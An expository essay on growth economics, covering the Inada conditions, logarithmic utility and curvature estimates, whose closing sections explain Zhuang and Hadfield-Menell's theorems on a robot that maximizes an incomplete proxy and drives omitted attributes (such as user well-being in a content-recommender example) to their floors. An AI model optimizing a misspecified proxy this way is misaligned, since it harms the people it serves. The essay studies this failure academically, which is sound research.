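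Koopmans assumed that utility u(x) is increasing and strictly concave, and defined it for every positive level of consumption per worker x. "Instead of introducing a subsistence minimum", he added a separate requirement about very low consumption, which he says gives a strong incentive to avoid such periods as far as feasible. The requirement appears to be that u(x) falls to minus infinity as x nears zero, which fits with his defining u only for positive x. Koopmans also admitted giving up some realism for "mathematical simplicity", but he was referring to adding utility up over time, which implies that people's consumption in one decade does not affect the value they get from consumption in another.

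David Cass, in a paper of the same year, assumed that marginal utility goes to infinity as consumption nears zero. On this reading, Koopmans's assumption is stronger. Suppose a society normally consumes 1 unit per worker and goes through a year with none. If utility is 2√x, which meets Cass's condition, the year costs 2 units of utility, and ten later years at 1.21 units of consumption make up for it exactly. If utility is ln x, which falls without bound as x nears zero, no amount of later consumption makes up for the year.

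Spear and Young argue in *Optimum Savings and Optimal Growth* that ideas passed between Cass and Koopmans through Uzawa during 1963, although economists often describe the two papers as independent discoveries. Cass was Uzawa's doctoral student, and he said he did not know of Ramsey's paper until he had written the first chapter of his thesis. When Koopmans described his work on the problem, Uzawa interrupted to say that one of his graduate students had already done it. Uzawa, who had put the limits on production, thus supervised the thesis that helped make the parallel limit on utility standard, though Spear and Young's history concerns optimal growth in general and does not trace the boundary condition itself.

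Koopmans and Cass both began with poor countries in mind. Koopmans wrote his paper for a Vatican study week on development planning, and Cass's thesis opened by asking how much an underdeveloped country should save. Spear and Young found that Cass dropped nearly all of this from the published article. The behaviour of utility near zero directly affects advice to a poor country, because a plan that starves one generation to build machines for the next can rank highly if starvation lowers utility only a little.

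### Why optimal saving uses the condition

Suppose Karim has one day's ration of food to last two days, he values both days equally, and 60% of whatever he keeps overnight spoils. If his utility each day is ln(1 + c), where c is the number of rations he eats, he eats everything today, because keeping a hundredth of the ration would lower today's utility by 0.005 and raise tomorrow's by only 0.004. If his utility is ln c, he keeps half, and eats 0.5 today and 0.2 tomorrow. The slope of ln(1 + c) is 1 at zero, so tomorrow's first mouthful is not valuable enough to outweigh the spoilage. With ln c, the first mouthful always outweighs the spoilage because the slope rises without bound as c nears zero.

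The calculation also shows what economists gain from the condition. Consider an economy that chooses each period how much output to consume and how much to keep as capital, with weight β on the next period's utility. If it consumes a little less now, it loses u′(c_t) per unit, and it gains β·f′(k_{t+1})·u′(c_{t+1}) in the next period. When both consumption and saving are positive, it can shift a little in either direction, so on the best plan the gain and the loss must be equal:

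u′(c_t) = β·f′(k_{t+1})·u′(c_{t+1}).

This is the Euler equation, from which economists derive most results about optimal saving. When consumption or saving is zero, a person can shift between them in only one direction, and the equation weakens to an inequality. Karim is in that position when his utility is ln(1 + c), and the two sides are 0.5 and 0.4. When his utility is ln c, both sides equal 2.

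Aliprantis, Camera and Ruscitti (2007), in *Interior Optima and the Inada Conditions*, prove that under the Inada conditions the best plan always has positive consumption and positive saving, and they attribute the conditions' popularity to this result. If the economy saves nothing, it has no output or consumption from the next period on, so the first unit saved would have an infinite marginal return, and saving nothing cannot be best. If it saves everything, consumption today is zero and its marginal utility is infinite, while the marginal value of a large stock of capital is finite, so consuming a little must be better.

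In that proof, u is bounded and u(0) = 0, so consuming nothing causes only a finite loss of utility. The Euler equation still holds with equality, so it doesn't require utility to fall to minus infinity. With 2√c, Karim also eats on both days, about 0.71 of a ration on the first and 0.11 on the second.

The infinite slope on production is also unnecessary for this purpose. If marginal utility is infinite at zero and capital has any positive marginal product there, the first unit saved has an infinite return. In *Stochastic Optimal Growth with Bounded or Unbounded Utility*, Kamihigashi (2006) confirms that the Euler equation holds in a model with random productivity shocks, without the Inada conditions on production.

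### Economies that shrink to nothing

The condition on the marginal product of capital near zero matters much more when the economy faces random shocks. In 1972, William Brock and Leonard Mirman showed that an optimally managed economy with random productivity settles into a stable pattern of fluctuation in which capital never dwindles away. Most extensions of their theorem assume that the marginal product is infinite at zero, and Kamihigashi studied what happens without that assumption.

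In his simplest case, output is s·f(k), where s is a random shock with an average of 1. Let m be the highest value of f(k)/k. For a concave f with f(0) = 0, m is finite exactly when the slope of f at zero is finite. Even an economy that consumes nothing can multiply its capital in one period by at most s·m. Over many periods, its capital is therefore at most the starting stock times the product of these factors, and their average logarithm determines whether that product grows or shrinks. Call the average logarithm of the shock −ν, where ν is never negative and is larger for more volatile shocks. If ln m is less than ν, capital converges to zero with probability 1, at a rate of at least roughly ν − ln m per period.

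Suppose each unit of capital yields 1.5 units of output on average, and a shock multiplies output by 1.8 or 0.2 with equal chances. If nobody consumes anything, expected growth is 50% a period. But a good period multiplies capital by 2.7 and a bad one by 0.3, so one of each multiplies it by 0.81. Good and bad periods are equally common in the long run, so the economy loses about a fifth of its capital for each such pair, and its capital shrinks toward zero. The expected stock still grows because the tiny chance of a very long run of good periods dominates the average.

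If the production function is instead √k, the shocks are the same, and the economy saves half its output, the logarithm of capital each period is half its previous value plus a random term. Suppose a disaster divides capital by 100 and later shocks are unchanged. After one period, capital is a tenth of what it would otherwise have been, and after two it is about a third. No run of bad shocks does permanent damage, because capital becomes more productive without limit as it becomes scarce.

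Whether an economy can go extinct thus depends on an assumption adopted for convenience. Kamihigashi argued that the only justification for the infinite slope at zero seems to be mathematical convenience, and in the abstract of his paper's first version he called the condition "difficult to justify on economic grounds". His result also holds for every objective. Even if a society regarded zero consumption as infinitely bad, its consumption would still fall to zero in the limit, because saving everything would not prevent the decline. The objective does matter when volatility is lower. In *Stochastic Growth, Conservation of Capital and Convergence to a Positive Steady State*, Mitra and Roy (2022) derive a condition for an optimal plan to avoid extinction when productivity is bounded, and this condition depends on how averse to risk society is.

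### Doubts at the time

Economists in the 1960s objected mostly to assumptions of two-sector growth theory other than the boundary conditions. In a 1961 note on Uzawa, quoted by HET Website, Solow found it paradoxical that stability should depend on "such a casual property of the technology" as which sector uses more capital per worker. He also questioned the division into capitalists who save and workers who spend. Uzawa recalled that he had found this division natural until Solow pointed out how it differed from Solow's own model, in which everybody saves the same fraction of income.

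Frank Hahn was harsher in 1965. He wrote that everything in these models depends on there being only one equilibrium at each moment, and that the assumptions economists used to secure this were "all terrible assumptions". The rest, he added, was about ensuring a steady state with positive wages and profits. The Inada limits serve that second purpose, so his criticism fits Uzawa's capital-intensity assumption much better than it fits them.

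Solow's 1956 paper opens by saying that all theory rests on assumptions that are not quite true, and that an assumption needs to be reasonably realistic when the conclusions depend on it sensitively. This test suits the limits better than Hahn's remark does. The infinite slope of production at zero passes easily for an economy that saves a fifth of its output and has no large shocks, because any slope above a modest number gives the same steady state. It fails for Kamihigashi's volatile economies, where an economy can survive with an infinite slope but go extinct with a very large finite one.

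On the utility side, Cass's infinite slope is mainly a convenience that keeps the Euler equation exact. Koopmans made his assumption for a substantive reason, stating that he wanted plans to avoid near-starvation. He also knew that it stood in for a subsistence minimum, which is a positive amount of consumption. Under his assumption, the penalty becomes infinite only at zero, and the choice of u determines how severe it is for people starving on slightly more than nothing.

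## Logarithmic utility: convenience, balanced growth and evidence

Growth theorists most often choose the logarithm when they need a particular utility function. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli derived it in a 1738 Latin paper, which Louise Sommer translated in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*. He wanted to explain why people would pay so little for a bet with infinite average winnings.

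### Bernoulli's derivation

Bernoulli's cousin Nicolas had devised the bet. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling with each further toss. The first toss adds ½ × 1 ducat to Paul's average winnings, the second adds ¼ × 2 and the third ⅛ × 4. Every possible toss adds half a ducat, so the average is infinite. Nicolas remarked that any fairly reasonable man would still gladly sell the chance for twenty ducats.

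Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to average the utility of the prizes instead of the prizes themselves. He assumed that a small gain adds utility in proportion to the gain and in inverse proportion to what the person already owns. If someone who owns x gains a small amount dx, utility rises by b·dx/x, where b is a constant. Adding up these small steps from a starting fortune x₀ to a fortune x gives

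u(x) − u(x₀) = b·ln(x/x₀).

Doubling a fortune therefore adds the same utility whatever its size. By this rule, Paul's chance is worth about four ducats to him if he owns 100 and about six if he owns 1,000.

The formula falls to minus infinity as x nears zero. Bernoulli counted as possessions food, clothing and anything else that satisfies a want, as well as the ability to earn, so nobody possesses nothing "unless he starves to death". In his example, a beggar who collects ten ducats a year would refuse fifty ducats in exchange for never begging or earning again, because he would die once he had spent them. If he would accept no less than 100 ducats, then his wealth is 100 ducats, although people would say that he owns nothing. In the original version of logarithmic utility, the singular point is therefore death by starvation rather than having no money.

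Bernoulli also calculated that a person with wealth x₀ should stake at most x₀a/(x₀ + a) on an even chance of winning a. Someone who owns 100 ducats should stake at most 50 to win 100, at most 90 to win 900, and at most 99 to win 9,900. Bernoulli concluded that a man who risks his whole fortune is a simpleton, however large the possible gain.

Bernoulli claims that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to wealth. To support this, he compares two people, one with 100,000 ducats and the other with 100,000 half-ducats, and says that a ducat matters to the first exactly as much as a half-ducat matters to the second. Though plausible, this assumes most of what he wants to prove. Under CRRA utility with curvature γ, a 1% gain in wealth x adds about 0.01·x^(1−γ) units of utility, which is the same for rich and poor only if γ = 1. Bernoulli did not think his rule was universal. He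 mentions a rich prisoner who needs 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom, and who would value them more than a poorer free man would.

The mathematician Gabriel Cramer had already solved the puzzle in a letter of 1728, which Bernoulli quotes. Cramer suggested that satisfaction might grow with the square root of wealth, so that 40 million ducats please a person twice as much as 10 million. He calculated that the bet is then worth about 2.9 ducats. Unlike the logarithm, the square root stays finite at zero. Both functions explain why Paul would sell, so the bet is not evidence for the logarithm over the square root.

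### Closed forms

The logarithm makes some difficult problems easy. The best-known case is an example from William Brock and Leonard Mirman's 1972 work on growth with random shocks. An economy with capital k produces A·k^α, where A is its productivity and α is a number between 0 and 1. All the capital wears out within the period. The economy consumes c and keeps the rest as next period's capital k′. It gives next period's utility a weight of β. When u(c) = ln c, marginal utility is 1/c, and the Euler equation is

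1/c = β·(αA·k′^(α−1))·(1/c′),

where c′ is next period's consumption.

Suppose the economy always saves the same fraction s of its output. Let y and y′ be output in the two periods. Then c = (1 − s)y and c′ = (1 − s)y′, and the marginal product of capital is αy′/k′. Putting these into the equation gives

1/[(1 − s)y] = αβ·y′/[k′·(1 − s)y′] = αβ/[(1 − s)k′].

Next period's output cancels, leaving k′ = αβ·y, so the saving rate is s = αβ and

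k′ = αβA·k^α.

With α = ½, β = 0.8 and A = 5, the economy saves 40% of its output every period. If it starts with one unit of capital, it produces 5, consumes 3 and saves 2. In the next period it produces 7.07, consumes 4.24 and saves 2.83. Capital approaches 4, where the economy produces 10 and consumes 6.

The terms cancel because higher productivity has two exactly offsetting effects on saving. If next period's productivity doubles, each unit saved yields twice as much, but people also consume twice as much, which under logarithmic utility halves the value of each extra unit. News about productivity therefore doesn't change the saving rate, and the formula still holds when A is random. With γ = 2, doubling consumption would cut marginal utility to a quarter, so people would save less when they expected high productivity. In most cases without logarithmic utility, economists have to calculate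 the best plan numerically.

The convenience of logarithmic utility is appealing regardless of any evidence about people. It also depends on two other special assumptions, about the production function and the depreciation of capital. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, use the same combination to solve a model in which people also choose how much to work. They consider full depreciation acceptable because the model's period can be long.

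### Steady growth and hours of work

The second reason for using the logarithm comes from facts about growth. In the United States, output and consumption per person have grown at fairly steady rates for more than a century, and the ratios of consumption and capital to output have stayed roughly constant. King, Plosser and Rebelo (1988), in *Production, Growth and Business Cycles I*, restricted preferences so that their model economy would grow steadily with constant hours of work, since postwar American data showed no trend in hours.

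Suppose Karim's utility is u(c) − v(h), where c is consumption and v(h) is the burden of working h hours. He works until the pay for the last hour is worth just as much to him as the hour costs:

w·u′(c) = v′(h),

where w is his wage per hour. If his wage doubles over the years and he keeps working the same hours, his consumption doubles too. The right-hand side has not changed, so u′(c) must have halved. The same has to be true for a wage three times as high, or 1% higher, which means that c·u′(c) is constant. That is Bernoulli's assumption again, and the only function that satisfies it is the logarithm, up to a choice of zero and unit.

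With any curvature other than the logarithmic case, γ = 1, hours worked trend up or down as wages and consumption grow. If both double, the value to Karim of an hour's pay is multiplied by 1.41 when γ = ½, so he works more, and halved when γ = 2, so he works less.

The derivation depends on consumption and work entering utility as two separate terms. In the general class of King, Plosser and Rebelo, utility is a power of c·v(h), where v now falls as hours rise, and constant hours do not determine the power. For example, a person with utility 2√(cℓ), where ℓ is hours of leisure, keeps the same hours when wages double, because the euros he would give up for one more hour of leisure, c/ℓ, also double. But his utility falls only to zero as consumption falls to zero. Constant hours therefore imply that utility is unbounded below only if economists also assume it is separable, and data on hours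 provide no support for that assumption.

Unlike the argument about closed forms, the balanced-growth argument depends on an observation, that hours worked stay roughly constant over the long run, and it fails if that observation is false. Boppart and Krusell argue that it is. In 25 countries between 1870 and 1998, average yearly hours per person fell by about 0.46% a year. Hours per worker outside farming in the United States fell by about 0.3% a year from 1830 to 2015. The postwar American figures look flat because a growing share of adults took jobs while each worker put in fewer hours, so Boppart and Krusell treat them as an exception.

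They then ask which utility functions make hours fall at a constant rate while wages and consumption grow at constant rates. The resulting class is the one that King and colleagues used, except that hours are multiplied by a power of consumption inside v, so an hour of work becomes more burdensome as consumption rises. If productivity grows by a factor g, hours change by a factor g^(−ν) and consumption grows by a factor g^(1−ν), where ν is the new parameter. Productivity growth of 2% a year and a fall in hours of 0.4% a year imply that ν is about 0.2.

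If utility is separable and hours fall as wages rise, the curvature of utility from consumption, γ, must be above 1. The burden of the last hour is commonly assumed to be proportional to h^(1/θ), where θ measures how strongly hours respond to a temporary change in wages. Each year wages rise by 2%, hours fall by 0.4% and consumption rises by about 1.6%. The value of an hour's pay therefore changes by 2 − 1.6γ per cent, and the burden of the last hour by −0.4/θ per cent. The two must be equal, so γ is 1.5 if θ = 1 and 1.75 if θ = ½. As θ grows without limit, γ falls towards 1.25. The fall in hours therefore rules out separable logarithmic utility. The functions that replace it fall even faster as consumption nears zero, provided the same formula holds at every level of consumption.

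Boppart and Krusell's class also includes a version of logarithmic utility in which hours and consumption are not separate terms. Irmen (2023), in *Endogenous Working Hours, Overlapping Generations, and Balanced Neoclassical Growth*, uses this version in a model of people who live for two periods to account for the decline in hours per worker since 1870.

### Estimates of curvature

Economists have also tried to measure γ directly, sometimes by asking people how happy they are. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2007), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Respondents rated their happiness or satisfaction on numerical scales, which were all converted to run from 0 to 10. The researchers removed the effects of age, sex, education, marriage and employment, divided people into 20 groups by income, and plotted average happiness against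 the logarithm of income. In every survey the points for the middle groups lay close to a straight line, as logarithmic utility predicts. When they estimated γ, they got values between 1.19 and 1.34, so the best fit is slightly more curved than the logarithm. With γ = 1.25, an extra euro is worth about 18 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income, compared with 10 times under the logarithm.

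The estimates apply to a restricted group. Layard and colleagues included only people aged 30 to 55, whose current income is a good guide to their usual income, and excluded those whose income was unusually high or low for someone with their characteristics. They fitted the line to the middle 90% of the remaining sample, and it does not fit outside that range. They suspect that people who report very low incomes are misreporting or having an untypical year. This is plausible, since someone with no income for a year may be living on savings. But the exclusions remove the people whose answers would be most informative about utility near zero.

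The method also cannot record an unbounded loss. It treats the answer on the survey scale as utility itself, apart from some compression near the top that Layard and colleagues tested and found unimportant, and the lowest possible answer is 0. A straight line in the logarithm of income must reach 0 at some positive income, and respondents with less income than that have no lower answer to give.

Other methods use people's choices instead of their answers. Groom and Maddison applied four of them in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK* (2018).

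The first assumes that income tax is meant to cost every taxpayer the same amount of utility. Under CRRA utility, this implies

γ = ln(1 − marginal tax rate)/ln(1 − average tax rate).

For instance, if someone pays 20% of his income in tax and 28% on his last pound, γ is about 1.5. If γ were 1, the tax would take the same share of everybody's income. The second method uses the Euler equation to compare consumption growth with the interest rate. When γ is high, people strongly dislike uneven consumption, so a higher interest rate raises consumption growth only a little. The third method estimates γ from how demand for a good responds to income and prices, assuming that each good adds a separate term to utility. The fourth is based on how much more than their expected loss people pay for insurance.

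The four methods gave similar results, which Groom and Maddison combined into a central estimate of 1.5. The confidence interval excludes 1, the value in the British government's official guidance. The agreement between the methods is fairly strong evidence for a curvature above 1 at ordinary British incomes, but it is not evidence about destitution, because the first method leaves out people who earn too little to pay income tax and the fourth leaves out people with nothing to insure. The first method also assumes that parliaments aim at equal sacrifice, although they can have other motives for a progressive tax.

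### De La Grandville's objection

If people valued consumption logarithmically, economists could calculate how much a nation should save. Olivier de La Grandville argues in *Why Is Traditional Optimal Growth Theory Mute* that the answers have been absurd ever since Frank Ramsey's first attempt in 1928. Ramsey made up a table of utilities for family incomes, from 2 at £150 a year to a maximum of 8 at £5,000. It implied that a family with £500 should save £300, or 60%. Ramsey called this rate "greatly in excess of that which anyone would suggest".

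Later calculations also gave implausibly high saving rates. In one of his 1961 calculations, Richard Goodwin used the logarithm of consumption above a subsistence level and found a saving rate of 59% after 24 years. Robert King and Sergio Rebelo found in 1993 that under logarithmic utility an economy with little capital should save nearly 50% at first and 25% after thirty years. De La Grandville's calculations for the logarithm give initial saving rates between 41% and 64%, depending on how easily labour and capital can replace each other. In most cases he has to raise γ to about 6 to bring the rate down to about 10%. Doubling consumption then divides marginal utility by 64, which he thinks would describe hardly anybody. Raising γ this far also raises the long-run return on capital from 6% to 16%. He proposes dropping concave utility and having society maximize the discounted sum of consumption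 itself.

Much of the trouble comes from starting the calculations with little capital. The growth rates that de La Grandville reports for his logarithmic economy imply that it begins with capital worth about one year's output, so each extra unit of capital earns about 33% a year. Heavy saving may be sensible at such a return. In the long run, with the same parameters and a Cobb–Douglas production function, capital is worth about 5.6 years' output and has to grow by 3% a year. The economy therefore saves about 17% of output, which is within the range he calls reasonable. King and Rebelo also started from a very high return on capital, 105%. They concluded that countries' growth cannot be mainly catching up from too little capital, which is a conclusion about growth as much as about utility.

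De La Grandville's second test starts an economy in the state his own solution recommends and then applies concave utility. Saving heads towards 100% of output, and consumption falls. But he also fixes the first year's consumption at the level his solution gives, which a planner with logarithmic utility would not choose. With these parameters, the economy starts with more capital than such a planner wants in the long run, so the best plan is to consume more from the start. The falling path is the result of starting a plan at the wrong level of consumption, and is little evidence about concave utility.

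His remedy has its own problem, in exactly the case that the Inada condition on utility was designed to handle. If society maximizes the discounted sum of consumption, and an extra unit of capital earns more than the discount rate, postponing consumption always increases that sum. The best plan is then to consume nothing until the return has fallen to the discount rate. A society that started with capital equal to one year's output and followed this plan would starve while it accumulated more capital.

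The objection still has some force, because nations do not save as though they were maximizing logarithmic utility from the starting points that these models assume. But observed saving can't show whether the logarithm is too curved or not curved enough. De La Grandville's table of results fits low initial saving rates only with a higher γ, for which the loss at zero is also infinite, yet his remedy is to set γ to zero.

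### Agreement above a threshold

All these estimates come from people who have enough to live on. Let T be the lowest level of consumption in some set of data, say €10 a day. Consider three utility functions that all equal ln(c/T) when c is at least T. Below T, they continue as

- ln(c/T), the same formula;
- 2√(c/T) − 2;
- 1 − T/c.

At T, all three equal 0 and have slope 1/T, so each graph continues smoothly through the threshold, and each stays concave. All three also have infinite marginal utility at zero.

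| Consumption per day | Logarithm | Square root below €10 | 1 − T/c below €10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| €10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| €5 | −0.69 | −0.59 | −1 |
| €1 | −2.3 | −1.4 | −9 |
| 10 cents | −4.6 | −1.8 | −99 |
| 0.1 cent | −9.2 | −1.98 | −9,999 |
| limit at zero | −∞ | −2 | −∞ |

No sample of people who consume at least €10 a day, however large, could show which of these functions is right. The gap between the first two grows without limit as consumption nears zero. As with Suen's modified function, people's choices distinguish them only if some outcome falls below the threshold.

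The Brock–Mirman example shows that the choice of utility function below the threshold matters little for growth theory. The economy never consumes less than 3 units, so if the square-root continuation replaces the logarithm below 1 unit, the Euler equation still holds along the whole path. Utility is also still concave, so the best plan stays the same. A model can therefore fit the data perfectly whether or not its utility function is unbounded below.

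A fair objection to the square-root version is that it makes starvation too mild, since falling from the threshold T to zero lowers utility by only 2 units, the same as falling from €74 a day to €10. But the loss can be made larger without being infinite. If curvature below the threshold is some number q less than 1, falling from T to zero lowers utility by 1/(1 − q) units, which is always finite but grows without limit as q approaches 1. The loss is 100 units with q = 0.99 and 10,000 with q = 0.9999.

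Data from poorer people would lower the threshold and would be worth having. The data would still stop at some positive level of consumption, because people who consume too little die.

A defender of the logarithm can reply that scientists often extend simple formulas beyond their data, and that a formula with γ near 1 has worked over a wide range of incomes. American income per person grew about eightfold in the 115 years to 2012, by the figures de La Grandville quotes. This would be a good argument if nothing important changed below that range, but under the logarithm, going from 10 cents' worth of food a day to 5 cents' worth does as much harm as going from €100 to €50. A person can't live on either of the first two amounts, so there is no reason to expect a rule about proportions to hold there.

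### Goods that people do not buy

Unlike the infinite loss, the infinite slope at zero has a consequence that anyone can check in a shop. If the first small amount of a good has infinite marginal utility and a finite price, a household with any money should buy some. Suppose Karim's utility is a sum of terms a·ln x, one for each good. He then spends a fixed share of his budget on each good, in proportion to its a. If oysters become a hundred times more expensive, he buys a hundredth as many, but he still buys some.

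Households buy none of most goods in any given week. Some of these zeros are misleading. A packet of salt lasts for months, so households use salt in weeks when they buy none, and cars are not sold in small fractions. But a vegetarian buys no beef in any week, and a non-smoker never buys cigarettes.

Terence Wales and Alan Woodland showed in 1983 how to estimate demand from data of this kind, using purchases of different kinds of meat. Let λ be the utility that a household gets from spending another euro elsewhere. If it buys a good, the good's marginal utility per euro must equal λ. If it buys none, the marginal utility per euro of the first unit must be no more than λ, which is possible only if marginal utility at zero is finite. Wales and Woodland let tastes vary randomly between households. The amount of a good that a household buys determines its taste for that good exactly, while a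 zero only puts an upper limit on it. The estimates are the parameter values that make the observed purchases and zeros most likely.

In 2008 Chandra Bhat, who studies transport, set out a widely used version of such a model. In its logarithmic case, the utility of an amount x of a good is

ψ·t·ln(x/t + 1),

where ψ and t are positive. Like the shifted logarithm ln(c + t) that happiness researchers use, it has a finite level and a finite slope at zero. The slope is ψ at x = 0 and half of that at x = t.

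For example, let x be dozens of oysters, with ψ = 1.5 and t = 2, and suppose a euro spent elsewhere gives Karim 0.1 units of utility. At €20 a dozen, the first oysters give him 1.5/20 = 0.075 units per euro, so he buys none. He starts buying when the price falls below €15. At €12 a dozen, he buys half a dozen, because his marginal utility is then 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 per dozen, or 0.1 per euro. With plain logarithmic utility, he would buy some oysters at any price.

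Hours of work can also be zero. Boppart and Krusell do not impose conditions that would keep everybody working, because it seems reasonable to them that people with enough wealth or low enough productivity choose not to work.

None of this shows that food has a finite marginal utility at zero, because households that buy no oysters still buy something to eat. Suppose the utility of food is ln(bread + rice). For someone with four units of rice, the first unit of bread has a marginal utility of about ¼, and buying no bread may be sensible. But if both run out, utility falls to minus infinity. The Inada condition therefore fails for each food but holds for food as a whole. Bhat's model allows the same arrangement, since it can include one broad good that everybody consumes, usually all remaining spending, whose logarithm has no added 1.

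Spending patterns also give some support to this reply. The statistician Ernst Engel found in 1857 that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food. A sum of plain logarithms can't reproduce this, because it keeps the shares fixed. If each category has its own CRRA term, the percentage change in spending on a category when the budget changes is inversely proportional to the category's curvature. Suppose that when a family's budget rises by 10%, its spending on food rises by 5% and its spending on everything else by 12%. Food then has 2.4 times the curvature of everything else. If γ = 1 for everything else, food has γ = 2.4, well above the level at which the loss at zero becomes infinite. This estimate again comes from families that have food, so although it makes food more likely than most goods to be essential, it can't show what happens at zero.

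How finely someone divides the world into attributes therefore affects whether infinite marginal utility is believable. If Karim's budgeting program leaves out bread but counts rice, he loses at most the small pleasure of variety, whereas nothing else in his budget can substitute for food if the program leaves that out.

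## How omitting one attribute produces unbounded loss

If Karim tells his budgeting program to maximize the money he has left after buying food, the program buys no food. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when a program of this kind can harm its owner without limit. The Inada condition and logarithms do not appear in their theorems, and connecting the theorems with either requires a change of variables.

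### The model

The model extends Karim's example to any number L of attributes. A state s = (s₁, …, s_L) has a true utility U(s) and a cost C(s), and each attribute i has a floor bᵢ. The proxy Ũ depends on fewer than L attributes. All three functions are continuous and rise with every attribute they depend on. A state is affordable if C(s) ≤ 0, and feasible if it is affordable and no attribute is below its floor.

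The person can change the world only through a robot that knows only the proxy. The robot starts from a feasible state and moves continuously through other feasible states. In the long run, Ũ approaches its upper limit over the feasible states, or grows without bound if it has no limit. The model doesn't specify the robot's path, so its conclusions hold for every method of optimization but, as Neth points out, can't be used to predict how soon the harm will arrive.

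In the paper's example of the content recommender, U is the sum of revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and C is the sum of their squares minus 100, which represents users' limited attention. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality, which make up the proxy, start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7. As the robot raises revenue and engagement quality together, diversity and well-being fall. True utility rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5, and falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement quality reach 7. The robot continues until they reach 7.07, where diversity and well-being are zero and true utility is 14.1. The last 1% increase in the proxy lowers true utility by almost 2 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted a curve with the same rise and fall, and found that every pair of proxy attributes ended in a loss.

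### Omitted attributes end at their floors

Theorem 1 states that if the robot's path settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. Suppose instead that the robot settled at a state s* where an omitted attribute k was above its floor. Lowering k by a small amount ε would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on k, and would reduce C, because C rises with every attribute. Since C is continuous, some attribute j that the proxy includes could then increase by a small δ without raising C above its value at s*. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so a robot that maximizes the proxy could not have settled at s*. If Karim's program left him €5 for food, it could still raise its proxy by moving one more euro to something the proxy includes.

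Because this proof does not involve true utility, Neth can extend the theorem to proxies that track only a correlate of what people value. Suppose a school cares only about how well pupils understand a subject but rewards test scores, and lessons that improve one take time from the other. Maximizing scores then reduces understanding to its minimum, even if pupils with high scores used to understand the subject best.

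An attribute at its floor can be harmless. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is x + 2y, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. If both floors are zero, the robot chooses y = 5 and x = 0, which is also the best state for the person. Theorem 1 shows that the omitted attributes end up at their floors, and a second theorem shows when that is harmful.

### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem depends on a compactness condition that ignores the floors. The condition holds if, for every utility level u, the set of affordable states with utility at least u, including states below the floors, is closed and bounded. The set is always closed because U and C are continuous, so only boundedness needs checking. As Neth explains it, the condition means that if you keep moving in any direction, you eventually run out of resources or fall below u.

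Another of Neth's examples meets the condition. True utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, the base-2 logarithm of 20, so any feasible state with a utility of at least 0 has both attributes between −4.32 and 4.32. If the required utility is −100, the lower bound falls to about −104 but remains finite. The example with x + 2y fails the condition. A person can always give up a unit of x to gain a unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so they could trade x for y forever and keep increasing their utility.

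If the condition took the floors into account, it would exclude almost nothing. With floors at zero, the feasible states in the x + 2y example form a triangle, so every part of that set is bounded. *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), the paper's supplement under an earlier title, is less clear about this because it states the condition in one place for the feasible set. It also names compactness as the key criterion for harm. The published paper states the condition for affordable states and adds a second criterion, that the floor of an omitted attribute must be low enough.

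Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem u-costly if true utility must end up at u or lower whenever the robot takes the proxy to its limit. (If the proxy keeps returning towards its limit without staying there, true utility must keep returning to u or lower.) Theorem 2 states that the compactness condition holds if and only if, for every number u, every proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that the problem is u-costly whenever the floor of k is below B.

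The proof that compactness leads to harm has four steps.

1. Ignore the floor of attribute k, and collect the affordable states that are worth at least u and respect all the other floors. By the compactness condition, this collection is closed and bounded. If it is empty, every feasible state is worth less than u and the proof is finished.
2. A continuous function reaches a highest value on a closed and bounded set. So one state in the collection, call it s^u, has the highest proxy value of all of them.
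3. Starting from s^u, lower k a little and use the saving to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy value is now higher than at s^u, so the new state must be worth less than u.
4. If the floor of k is low enough to permit this move, the robot can reach a higher proxy value than any state worth u or more can offer. On its way to the limit it must pass s^u's proxy value, and from then on true utility is below u.

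In the example with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, suppose the proxy is x and u is 0. Among the feasible states with utility at least 0, the highest x is 4.318, with y at −4.318. The floor on y therefore has to be below −4.32 for the robot to end with utility below 0. The robot's final utility is 0.32 if the floor is −4, −0.68 if it is −5, and −95.7 if it is −100.

The proof of the converse constructs a proxy that avoids unbounded loss. If the compactness condition fails for some u, there is an infinite sequence of feasible states with utility at least u in which some attribute goes to plus or minus infinity. If the attribute grows, the proxy can be that attribute alone, as with y in the x + 2y example. If it falls, the proxy can omit it and reward the others so that the proxy rises along the sequence. In either case, a robot can push the proxy to its limit while true utility keeps returning to u or above.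 The theorem is therefore about whether every proxy causes unbounded loss, and some proxies may still do so when the condition fails. In the x + 2y example, a robot that maximizes x loses one unit of utility for every unit of x it gains, for as long as y can fall.

In any single world with finite floors, the loss is bounded, because every feasible state is at least as good as the state with all attributes at their floors, and U is finite there. "Arbitrarily costly" therefore describes a series of worlds with lower and lower floors. Neth objects that real floors may be too high for the harm to occur.

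### Utility per unit of resources

Since compactness is hard to recognize at a glance, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a simpler test, based on a ratio that they call the sensitivity of an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The sensitivity of an attribute is its marginal utility divided by its marginal cost, or the utility a person gets per unit of resources spent on it. For example, if an extra hour of leisure gives Karim 0.6 units of utility and costs him €30 in wages, the sensitivity of leisure is 0.02 units per euro. If another euro of food gives him 0.1 units, he should work a little longer and spend the extra wages on food.

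Proposition 1 states that the compactness condition holds if

- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- the sensitivity of each attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually goes to zero;
- the marginal cost of each attribute never falls below some positive number η.

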